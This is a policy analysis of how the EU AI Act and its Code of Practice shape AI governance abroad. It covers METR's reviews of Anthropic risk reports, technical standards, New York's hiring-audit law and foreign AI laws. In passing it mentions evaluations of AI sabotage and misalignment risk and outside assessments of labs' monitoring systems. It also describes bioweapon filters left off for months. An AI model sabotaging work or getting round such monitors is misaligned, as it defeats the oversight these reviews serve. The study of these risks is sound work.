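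Labs also tighten safeguards because their models become more dangerous. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* called Astra the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, which meant it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI's own policy, which predates the Code, is enough to explain those safeguards.

Meta is a rough comparison case because it did not sign the Code. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all let METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. So a company can accept outside scrutiny without signing the Code. But Article 55 can still bind Meta, so the company is not free of EU influence.

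### What outside reviewers found

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public check on what a lab writes about itself. The risk reports cover some of the same topics as the confidential reports that go to the AI Office. METR began with a pilot report in 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found that the report presented its evidence clearly on the whole but needed more analysis in places.

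METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was more critical. It concerns Anthropic's February 2026 report, whose argument about AI research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get reliable answers to such surveys. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR updated the review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, so its criticism seems to have improved at least the document.

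Anthropic published its next report in August, and METR had far more access for this review. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR interviewed staff and received internal training metrics, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

METR questioned the August report's description of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version said AI was accelerating the research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private version's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Most of its team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models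 on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

1.97 is only slightly below 2, but the public version left out how unsure the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The review may have hastened that statement, though Anthropic had its own data and did not credit METR.

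Readers still have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, but it means the company controls what outsiders can check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) drew only on the internal version of the August report for a more limited review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They note that Anthropic redacted nothing but could have vetoed publication.

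The August report also shows that a safeguard can be missing where readers would expect it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its February verdict. The gap lasted 11 months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose. A less candid company could have left readers believing the filters were on.

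### What confidential reports leave unknown

The AI Office should be better placed than the public to catch such problems. A signatory must send it the full model report, so an official would see a lab's doubts even if the public summary omitted them. Because the report is confidential, the public cannot use it to check whether a test result ever delayed a release or whether a safeguard works only for European users. Regulators outside Europe, such as Brazil's, cannot check either, and the Code gives them no right to ask.

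Even a full model report can miss what happens before a launch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer when the data include its unreleased models. The Code requires a report only when a company puts a model on the market. The report must describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, which gives the AI Office some warning. But the company can meanwhile use a stronger model internally to build its successor.

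### Whether the Code stops companies backing out

Sceptics can argue that the Code changes nothing if it mostly records what labs already did. Supporters can reply that the Code makes it harder for companies to drop voluntary promises under competitive pressure. Labs have weakened several commitments since early 2025, and these cases offer only limited evidence for the supporters' view.

OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its list and restored it because of the Code, which fits the supporter's argument. But OpenAI calls its new approach exploratory, so the change is still mostly on paper.

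In April 2025 OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. The Code contains no such exception for safeguards, so a signatory would have to show that the risk was still acceptable, whatever its rivals did. The Code does exempt a model from the security duties if someone has published the weights of a more capable one, since stealing the weaker model would then add little danger.

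In February 2026, six months after the EU duties began to apply, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. It argued that stopping would not help if its competitors carried on. Anthropic had signed the Code, but that did not prevent the change. The Code still requires Anthropic to judge the risks acceptable before it proceeds, but Anthropic writes the criteria for that judgment.

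Companies also adjust thresholds as they learn more about their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to the rules on redaction and review. Mowshowitz expects labs to modify a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. That can be sensible if the old threshold measured the danger badly, but a threshold that moves whenever a model reaches it gives users little protection.

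Under the Code, a signatory that loosens its framework must record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office. The framework must also remain "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond what providers accept as best practice. This makes it harder for one lab to fall behind the others, but if all the leading labs lowered their standards together, best practice would fall too, and the AI Office would have a weaker basis for objecting.

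Outside evaluation has expanded. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. OpenAI started this as a pilot and could presumably end it. The Code separately requires independent testing before most major releases, which a lab racing a competitor would be tempted to skip to save weeks. If a signatory tried to skip the testing and the AI Office made it comply, American users would keep a protection that the company had wanted to withdraw. No such case was publicly known by early December 2026.

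## Whether rules for high-risk systems change systems used elsewhere

A frontier lab usually has one model for the whole world, but high-risk systems range from brain scanners to programs that sort CVs. In a 2022 analysis for Brookings, written while the Act was still a draft, Alex Engler distinguished AI inside manufactured products from AI used in services such as hiring and lending. Engler expected products to follow EU rules in most countries, but thought companies could adapt most services country by country.

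### A scanner and a hiring program

Suppose a company in Minnesota makes a brain scanner whose software flags possible strokes. The company already needs approval under EU medical device law to sell the scanner in Europe, so the AI Act adds requirements to a familiar procedure. According to Engler, the main addition is that the company must document, assess and monitor the AI itself as well as the product around it. If the company finds that the software misses more strokes in women and retrains it, American patients will probably benefit too.

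Engler explains this using the example of a conveyor belt. Factories keep products cheap by making them all alike, and a second version needs a second belt with its own tests. Software is easier to vary than hardware, but a medical device maker has to satisfy regulators that each version works. If the company kept the old stroke software for Americans, it would have to maintain two sets of clinical evidence and explain to American hospitals why they were getting the version that missed strokes in more women.

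A vendor in Chicago that screens CVs has much more freedom, since no American authority has to approve its program before sale. Engler notes that such vendors build many separate models for different vacancies, and sometimes for different regions because of language. The vendor could clean the training data and test for bias in its German model but not in its American one. Engler expected vendors to be selective about which requirements they followed outside the EU. They might keep automatic logs everywhere, because logs are useful and logging is easy to extend, but test less carefully where no regulator could check. Many would decline to pay for human oversight outside the EU. Lenders can also divide their systems by country, since they mostly rely on national credit records.

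Platforms such as LinkedIn are harder to split into EU and non-EU versions, because their models are trained on interactions among users in many countries. A company with staff in Texas and Lyon may want one system for managing employees in both offices, so the vendor might make the whole product comply with the EU rules. Or the vendor might charge more for using the software in the EU.

Since Engler wrote, it has become possible for a vendor to build CV screening on a single language model that reads dozens of languages, which removes one reason for having separate models. However, the vendor can still give that model different instructions or scoring rules in each country at little cost.

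The forecast for products has also become less certain. In July 2026 the European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one. The Commission can also limit individual duties under the Act where a product law already protects people equally well. In May the trade association DIGITALEUROPE complained in *AI omnibus* (2026) that medical devices, unlike machinery, would stay under both the AI Act and their own law. Which EU law led to a device's repair matters for judging the AI Act, even though it makes no difference to a patient in Ohio.

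Even a real improvement in the scanner will be hard to attribute to the EU. In 2021 the American, Canadian and British medical regulators jointly published principles for machine learning in medical devices, which already called for data that represent the intended patients. Engler also expected foreign exporters, governments and international standards bodies to influence the detailed EU rules for products, so the Minnesota company might follow a European requirement that American manufacturers helped write.

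### Companies that mention the Act

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, is the most widely reported evidence of the Act's influence on ordinary companies. It covers 2,972 companies worldwide. Hajdari reports for Euronews that 47% of the companies that cite the Act are headquartered outside the EU, but only a small group of companies cites it.

| What companies disclosed | Share | Approximate number of companies |
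|---|---|---|
| They follow a formal AI governance framework | 13% of the sample | 386 |
| That framework is, or includes, the AI Act | 53% of those 386 | 205 |
| They cite the Act and have headquarters outside the EU | 47% of those 205 | 96 |

The 96 companies make up about 3% of the sample. The share among all the world's companies is probably lower, because the researchers favoured firms with high market values and many employees. About 34 of the 96 (35%) are American, and more than half of those are in information technology. Hajdari quotes the Foundation describing the effect as "not yet broad-based".

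Companies based outside the EU can also be legally bound by the Act. Hajdari first writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but later explains that it also binds foreign firms. Some of the 96 companies may have no European business and follow the Act by choice, while others may be telling investors about a law that applies to them. To learn whether the Act's rules are spreading beyond its legal reach, researchers would have to ask which of these companies apply them to products the Act doesn't cover.

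Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO mainly used a language model to extract the data from annual reports, policies and company websites. The model recorded a practice only where a document stated it explicitly, analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their entries. This is a reasonable way to find out what companies say about AI, but it can't show whether a company that cites the Act has ever changed a product because of it. It also misses companies that do good work without publishing anything about it.

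The same data contain fewer signs of the work that the Act requires for high-risk systems. Only 12.4% of the companies reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems. Hajdari describes this as a policy of reviewing individual AI decisions, which would be much more demanding. For example, a person could oversee a hiring program by checking its monthly results, without anyone looking at the rejected applications.

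About 7% of companies reported assessing the effects of AI on human rights. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four check whether their AI could harm employees' rights, according to Hajdari. About 9% said they had controls against bias, but only 2% of that group, or about five companies, mentioned a third-party audit. Of the 447 companies that said they used AI in human resources, 7.4% reported consulting their diversity staff or using a diversity process on AI projects.

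Only some deployers of high-risk AI will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. Hajdari writes that this duty applies from August 2026 to companies using such AI in hiring, credit or healthcare, but the Omnibus moved it to December 2027 for the listed uses. A public employer will have to assess a hiring program, but most private employers will not. The low figures therefore show how little of this work companies were reporting before the law required it, not that companies are breaking the Act.

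Companies that cite the Act look better organised than most. Hajdari reports that the foreign ones do even better than EU companies on having an AI plan, board oversight and openness about data, while EU companies more often train their staff (49.4% against 40.6%). But large technology companies are more likely to have all these things anyway, and more likely to employ the lawyers who add a reference to the Act. The opinion article in The Brussels Times presents the data as a sign of growing EU influence, but accepts that the real test is whether people can find out that AI is being used and challenge a harmful result, not whether company policies mention the Act.

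### How technical standards could carry the rules

Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's vaguer phrases into instructions that an engineer can follow. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write them. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a system that conforms to it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, as JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains. A vendor can comply in some other way, but then has to show that its system meets the requirements.

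Standards can also reach companies that have never read the Act. A vendor in Chicago may buy a standard because a large customer asks for it, or because it provides a ready-made method for work the vendor already has to do. CEN's members include non-EU countries such as Britain, Switzerland and Turkey, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that members must follow common rules on making a European standard a national one. Britain has already issued the first AI Act standard as a British standard, as BSI's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) shows. British companies that sell only at home don't have to use it, but they can now find it in their national catalogue.

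According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2025 they decided to skip the final formal vote on a standard if its public consultation went well, leaving comments from the consultation for the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. A vendor may have to build its procedures around a first edition that the standards bodies already plan to revise.

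The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, and the Official Journal listed it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It sets out how providers should organise their work, including who is responsible, how they control a system throughout its life and what they document. The standard mainly helps with one article of the Act, on quality management, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates in declaring that it "changes everything". A well-run quality system makes a company more likely to notice and fix a biased hiring program, but the program could still be poor even if the company's procedures are good.

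The draft standard on risk management deals more directly with the system itself. It requires providers to identify hazards to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and control the risks, and check that the controls work. Providers must also set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) states that the draft does not specify acceptable risk levels. Two vendors could follow it correctly and choose different limits for how often their programs may wrongly reject a qualified applicant. This lets vendors set limits that suit very different products, but it also lets them set lenient ones.

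Other drafts may be more technical. The list published by Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, includes drafts on logging, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and ways of evaluating computer vision. If the bias standard specifies which groups vendors should compare, how much data they should use and when they should correct a difference, it could improve a hiring program in Chicago as well as one in Munich. If it only has vendors choose a suitable measure and record the choice, the two programs may have little in common beyond the form of their documentation.

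Many companies already use an international alternative, ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct problems. An outside certifier can confirm compliance. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic both had certificates by January 2025, before any European standard for the Act existed. The certificate covers the organisation's process, not whether a particular hiring program treats men and women alike or makes few mistakes.

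EN 18286 is also a process standard, so it differs less from the ISO standard than their legal status suggests. The European standard adds a link to the Act's requirements for a particular system, and eventually to the standards on risk, data and bias. In the Thomson Reuters data, about 10% of the companies with a formal framework cited ISO or IEC standards, while 53% cited the Act. However, an ISO certificate requires some outside checking, which citing the Act does not.

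European standards would spread more easily if international bodies adopted them too. But the European committee declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, citing Europe's particular context, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). That decision probably helped keep fundamental rights in the standards, because countries with very different views of those rights did not have to agree on the text. It also makes a vendor in India or Brazil less likely to come across the standards unless it sells to Europe.

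### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which was not prompted by the EU, has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023. It gives some idea of what happens when employers have to check such software and publish the results.

New York City's law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgment in hiring or promotion. Before using one, an employer needs an independent audit less than a year old. It must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. A long-standing American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the law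 lets the employer keep using the tool whatever the result. The audit need not cover age, so it could miss a tool that marks down older applicants.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These percentages don't measure compliance, because some of the 391 employers may not have used such tools. Even for employers that did, the city's rules apply only if the tool's score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a person's conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. A company that has a recruiter glance at the program's ranking before rejecting people could decide that the law doesn't apply, and outsiders would see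 only that it had published nothing. Employers with bad results have another reason not to publish, since a rejected applicant could use the audit in a discrimination case.

The city rarely checked whether companies complied. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and three-quarters never reached the right department.

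Most of the New York City employers studied did not publish an audit, so the law produced less paperwork than predicted by sceptics, who expect rules to generate documents but leave software unchanged. Neither investigation tested whether the few published audits had led anyone to repair a tool, so the law may have had effects that nobody has measured. Still, with so few audits published, applicants in New Jersey could hardly have gained much from them.

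The AI Act avoids some of the weaknesses of the New York law. It puts the main duties on the vendor, which knows more about the software than an employer, and requires the vendor to look for bias and also take measures against it. A vendor can argue that a program on the Act's list is not high-risk, unless it profiles people, as a tool that ranks job applicants normally does. The Act would still cover such a tool if a recruiter looked at the ranking. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The New York fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

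But most vendors of hiring software will check their own systems under the Act, whereas New York requires an independent auditor. A higher fine also changes little if the authority finds one violation where a more careful reviewer finds 17. National authorities in the EU will have to look for violations without waiting for complaints, because applicants seldom know that a program made the decision or how it treated anyone else.

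### What December 2027 will make it possible to test

The duties for hiring and credit systems begin on 2 December 2027. Until then, nobody can know how strictly national authorities will interpret them, which vendors will fix their products, or how many will leave the European market instead. It is also not yet clear whether the remaining standards will contain real tests. Evidence on the Minnesota scanner will come later, because the duties for AI in regulated products start in August 2028.

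Providers will have to register most high-risk systems on the Act's list in a public EU database, which people in other countries can read. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* predicted that the database would reveal more about how companies such as Uber and Lyft use algorithms to manage drivers. A drivers' union in Nairobi could learn from an entry that a system exists and what it is for, then ask whether the company also uses it in Kenya. The entry would not show how the system treats Kenyan drivers.

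Researchers could also use invented job applications to test whether vendors apply their European fixes elsewhere, by comparing the German and American versions of the same hiring program before the deadline and again a year later. The vendor might have applied its European fix in the United States if both versions became fairer, but not if only the German one did. Researchers would have to run the first tests before vendors start adapting their products, and they would need access through the vendors or a willing customer.

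Even a clear improvement in the American version of a hiring system could have an American cause. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a collective action to proceed against Workday, a large supplier of hiring systems, over a claim that its software discriminates against applicants over 40. A vendor that improves its software's treatment of older applicants in 2027 may be responding more to that case than to the threat of EU enforcement.

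## What AI laws outside the EU have borrowed

Legislators' reasons can be as hard to establish as vendors'. A foreign AI law may resemble the EU's because its drafters copied the EU law, because both laws drew on an older source, or because legislators in both places answered the same problem in a similar way.

### How to recognise a borrowed rule

In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025), the legal scholar Marco Almada describes ways for EU rules to enter foreign law besides lobbying by companies that already follow them. Almada writes that the EU can press its approach in treaty negotiations, train foreign regulators or help other countries build institutions.

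Almada also identifies two kinds of obstacle. The first is friction, which can arise when a country lacks the experts to apply the Act's rules, or when it protects fundamental rights more strongly than the Act does, so that copying the Act would not be enough. The second is active resistance from companies that find the rules too burdensome or from politicians who want a home-grown law. In March 2025, Almada expected the AI Act to have some influence abroad, but less than the GDPR.

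A shared arbitrary number is better evidence that one law copied another than shared words like "risk" and "transparency", which anyone regulating AI might use. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, while South Korea, California and New York all set theirs at 10<sup>26</sup>, the figure in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. They probably took their threshold from that order, even if they borrowed other things from the EU.

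Laws can also share wording because they drew on the same source. The AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and so do the definitions in Colorado's and California's laws. Someone who compared only Colorado's text with the EU's could wrongly conclude that Colorado had copied the EU. South Korea instead defines AI as an electronic implementation of human abilities such as learning and reasoning, which resembles neither the EU's definition nor Colorado's.

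Legislative records can show what the drafters read. A commission of jurists wrote the first version of Brazil's AI bill after studying regulation in about 30 OECD countries, and it used the EU's draft as one of its models. But a legislator may also cite the EU as a warning. Timing mainly helps to rule out influence, since anyone drafting an AI law after April 2021 could have read the European Commission's proposal.

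### Ten laws and bills compared

The table shows each law or bill as it stood in early December 2026. The last column compares it with the AI Act.

| Law or bill | Risk classes | Duties before release | Duties on frontier models | Regulator | Maximum penalty | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, in force since January 2026 | High-impact uses | Company assesses its own system and notifies users | Risk management and incident reports | Science ministry, which can inspect and order changes | 30 million won (about $20,000), deferred | Bans, conformity assessment |
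| Japan, in force since 2025 | None | None | None | Government can investigate and advise | None | Nearly all binding duties |
| Vietnam, in force since March 2026, later for existing systems | High, medium, low | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems | No separate class | Science ministry | Left to decrees | Systemic-risk class |
| Kazakhstan, in force since January 2026 | High, medium, minimal | Owners manage risks | None | AI ministry | Small administrative fines | EU-style conformity assessment |
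| Brazil, passed by the Senate, pending in the Chamber | Excessive, high, other | Impact assessment for high-risk systems | Extra duties for systemic risk | Data protection authority, with sector regulators | R$50 million or 2% of turnover | Product-safety certification |
| Peru, detailed rules in force since early 2026, in phases | Prohibited, high, acceptable | Documentation and oversight for high-risk uses | None | Digital government office | None of its own | Conformity assessment, fines |
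| Canada, lapsed in January 2025 | High-impact systems | Risk assessment and mitigation | Proposed in amendments | Commissioner under a minister | C$25 million or 5% of revenue | Bans, independent regulator |
| Colorado, 2024 law replaced in May 2026, new one starts January 2027 | Consequential decisions | Notices only | None | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation | Risk programmes, impact assessments |
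| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | None by use | Public report on each new model | Safety framework and incident reports | Attorney general; emergency office receives reports | $1 million per violation | Mandatory outside testing, power to recall |
| New York's RAISE Act, starts January 2027 | None by use | Similar to California | Similar to California, with faster incident reports | Attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million | Mandatory outside testing, power to recall |

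The table leaves out Norway, which CEPA notes is adopting the AI Act itself. As a member of the European Economic Area, Norway has agreed to adopt most EU single-market law, so its decision is weak evidence of the Act's appeal elsewhere.

Vietnam kept the conformity assessment that most countries dropped. Its officials may have learned about risk-based rules from South Korea as well as the EU. In October 2025, two months before Vietnam passed its law, a Vietnamese legal site republished the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's summary of the South Korean law, *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025). That shows interest in the Korean law, but not which provisions, if any, Vietnam took from it.

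### South Korea: familiar categories, lighter duties

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into its AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024. South Korea thus became the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with a comprehensive AI law, according to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The Act covers generative AI, "high-impact" AI and the most powerful models. The high-impact list overlaps with the EU's high-risk list on hiring, loans, healthcare and energy. It also includes student assessment, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, but only up to secondary school, whereas the EU covers education at all levels.

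Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that a Korean system with a use on the list is high-impact only if it could also significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights, which the company must judge. Under the science ministry's guidelines, a system generally falls outside the class if a person with real authority reviews its output and makes the final decision. The EU makes human oversight one of the duties for high-risk systems, but in Korea it can exempt a system from the high-impact duties.

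A loan officer who seriously reconsiders each score may protect applicants well, but the bank itself decides whether the review is serious enough. It must record its reasoning and can ask the ministry for an opinion, which does not bind a court. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, also sees a possible gap for lenders that build their own software. Such a lender could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and so owes them neither risk management nor notice that a program assessed them. Kang did not say this reading was correct, but asked the government to rule it out.

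Korean law requires companies with high-impact systems to manage risks, plan how to explain results, protect users, ensure human supervision and keep records for five years. They must also publish the main points of these plans. The developer and the company using the system share these duties, whereas the EU focuses on the provider. Companies need only make efforts to assess effects on fundamental rights, and Eichen adds that they may reuse the assessment they wrote for the EU AI Act. EU paperwork can therefore count directly towards compliance in Korea, though the ministry was still working out which documents it would recognise.

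South Korea's duties for the most powerful models are closer to the EU's. Developers must have a group independent of their engineers and marketers assess the risks, update the assessment every quarter and report a safety incident within 24 hours. Similar duties had already applied in the EU since August 2025 and in California since 1 January 2026, although *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that Korean officials called theirs a world first. Korean developers have three months to send in their documents after establishing that a model qualifies, so the ministry may see them only after the model's release.

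Min argues in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the threshold will exclude nearly every model and that the rules are largely symbolic. Min also objected that, under a September 2025 draft, a company using someone else's AI would have little to do once the developer had complied. As Eichen reads the later guidelines, such a company must still adapt the developer's measures to its own use and remains responsible for human oversight and records.

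Min's doubts about enforcement have held up better. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it would generally defer both investigations and fines unless AI caused serious harm, such as a death, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Even after that, companies face fines mainly for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a Korean representative, or defying the ministry's orders and inspections. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists the last two. A company with a poor risk plan would normally be fined only if it ignored an order to improve the plan.

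The grace period was due to end in January 2027, but on 8 December 2026 the Electronic Times reported that Korean employers had asked the government to extend it. They argued that it was unfair to fine companies before the detailed criteria were settled. They have a point, since the ministry is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and might not finish until mid-2027, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The government had not announced a decision on an extension.

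Companies have meanwhile concentrated on notices and labels. Of the 461 questions submitted online to the ministry's help desk by September, 212 concerned transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). The ministry's spending plans for 2027 also put less emphasis on safety, with under 30 billion won for safety and trust and over 6 trillion for AI performance and infrastructure (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). The gap exaggerates the neglect of safety because computing centres cost more than inspectors, but the safety budget has to cover more than inspections.

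Some Korean legislators want stricter rules. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes nine amendments that members of the National Assembly proposed between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would add job assignment and personnel management to the high-impact list, as the EU's list already does. Another would require developers to mark AI output in machine-readable form and service companies to label it for people, a division of duties much like the EU's. Both look borrowed, though the first bill's sponsors cited worries about excessive control of Korean workers, which could have led them to the same proposal without the EU's example. A third would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security. The amendment that passed in October instead makes training data from government projects easier to share, according to Newspim.

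### Brazil: what a legislature does to EU-style text

Brazil's Bill 2338, introduced in May 2023, also sorts AI by risk and bans some uses as "excessive". Its drafters added rights for people affected by AI, such as the right to an explanation, to contest a decision and to have a human review it. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions but leaves human review mostly to the GDPR. As Almada points out, the bill strengthens the rights side of the EU's approach. Brazil has so far avoided copying a product-safety law and forgetting about rights, a mistake that some scholars feared.

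The bill has changed considerably in Congress. The first version made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable for harm regardless of fault, while the version the Senate passed in December 2024 relies on existing civil and consumer law. Senators also removed social media recommendation systems from the high-risk list after objections from technology companies and their allies. These changes fit Almada's account of resistance, in which companies lobby against strict rules instead of bringing them to their home countries.

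Brazil's AI bill started with European categories, but its most contested provision, on copyright, was developed in Brazil. Caldero (2026) notes in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* that the bill would make AI developers pay rights holders, which the EU's AI Act does not do. Brazilian journalists, musicians and publishers therefore have their own reasons to support the bill.

The Chamber of Deputies has not yet voted on the bill. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because deputies were still drafting their text and wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The bill was still in the Chamber in November.

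Parts of it could become law in Brazil through a separate consumer bill. Later in June, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved that bill, which includes transparency duties, human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). A committee vote does not make the bill law, so the title of Mann's *Brazil Advances AI Consumer Protection Rules With Real Teeth* (2026) is premature. Until Congress passes one of these bills, an employer in São Paulo can use hiring software without any of the checks the bills propose.

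### California: parallel rules with common ancestors

Of the laws in the table, California's SB 53 most closely resembles the EU's Code of Practice. A large developer must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model it releases, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation, as the Code does, or require outside testing. But the public can read the reports developers publish under SB 53, while the EU's full reports are confidential.

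California appears to have developed its rules mostly in parallel with the EU. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had proposed safety protocols for frontier models in an earlier bill in February 2024, nine months before the first draft of the Code. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025. On 9 July, the day before the Commission published the final Code, Wiener announced a new version of SB 53, which he presented as a way to carry out the report's recommendations.

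Drafts of the Code had been public since November 2024, and the Californian experts discussed EU rules in their report. But both sides could also draw on the labs' own safety frameworks and the promises the labs made in Seoul. Together with the American threshold and the earlier Californian bill, these shared sources explain most of the resemblance without any copying from the EU.

The only open attempt to import the Code came from OpenAI. In August 2025, it urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code or made a safety agreement with the US government. Bradford and Almada describe similar lobbying, but by companies that want to impose EU duties on their rivals, whereas OpenAI wanted to avoid a second set of duties. California did not give signatories of the Code that exemption.

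New York's borrowing is much easier to establish. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she said it built on California's framework. The version legislators passed in June would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the rest of the act, including its reporting duties, closer to California's text. New York's act still differs in requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

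Colorado shortened its law in a similar way. Its 2024 act covered systems used for important decisions such as hiring and lending, and some American lawyers saw the EU's influence in it. It would have required companies to run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' effects. The legislature first postponed these duties, then replaced the act in May 2026 before they took effect. The new law keeps notices, explanations after an unfavourable decision and the chance of human review, but it does not require anyone to assess a system beforehand.

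### Federal controls with no EU origin

The strongest US intervention in the release of frontier models in 2026 was not borrowed from the EU. In June, President Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

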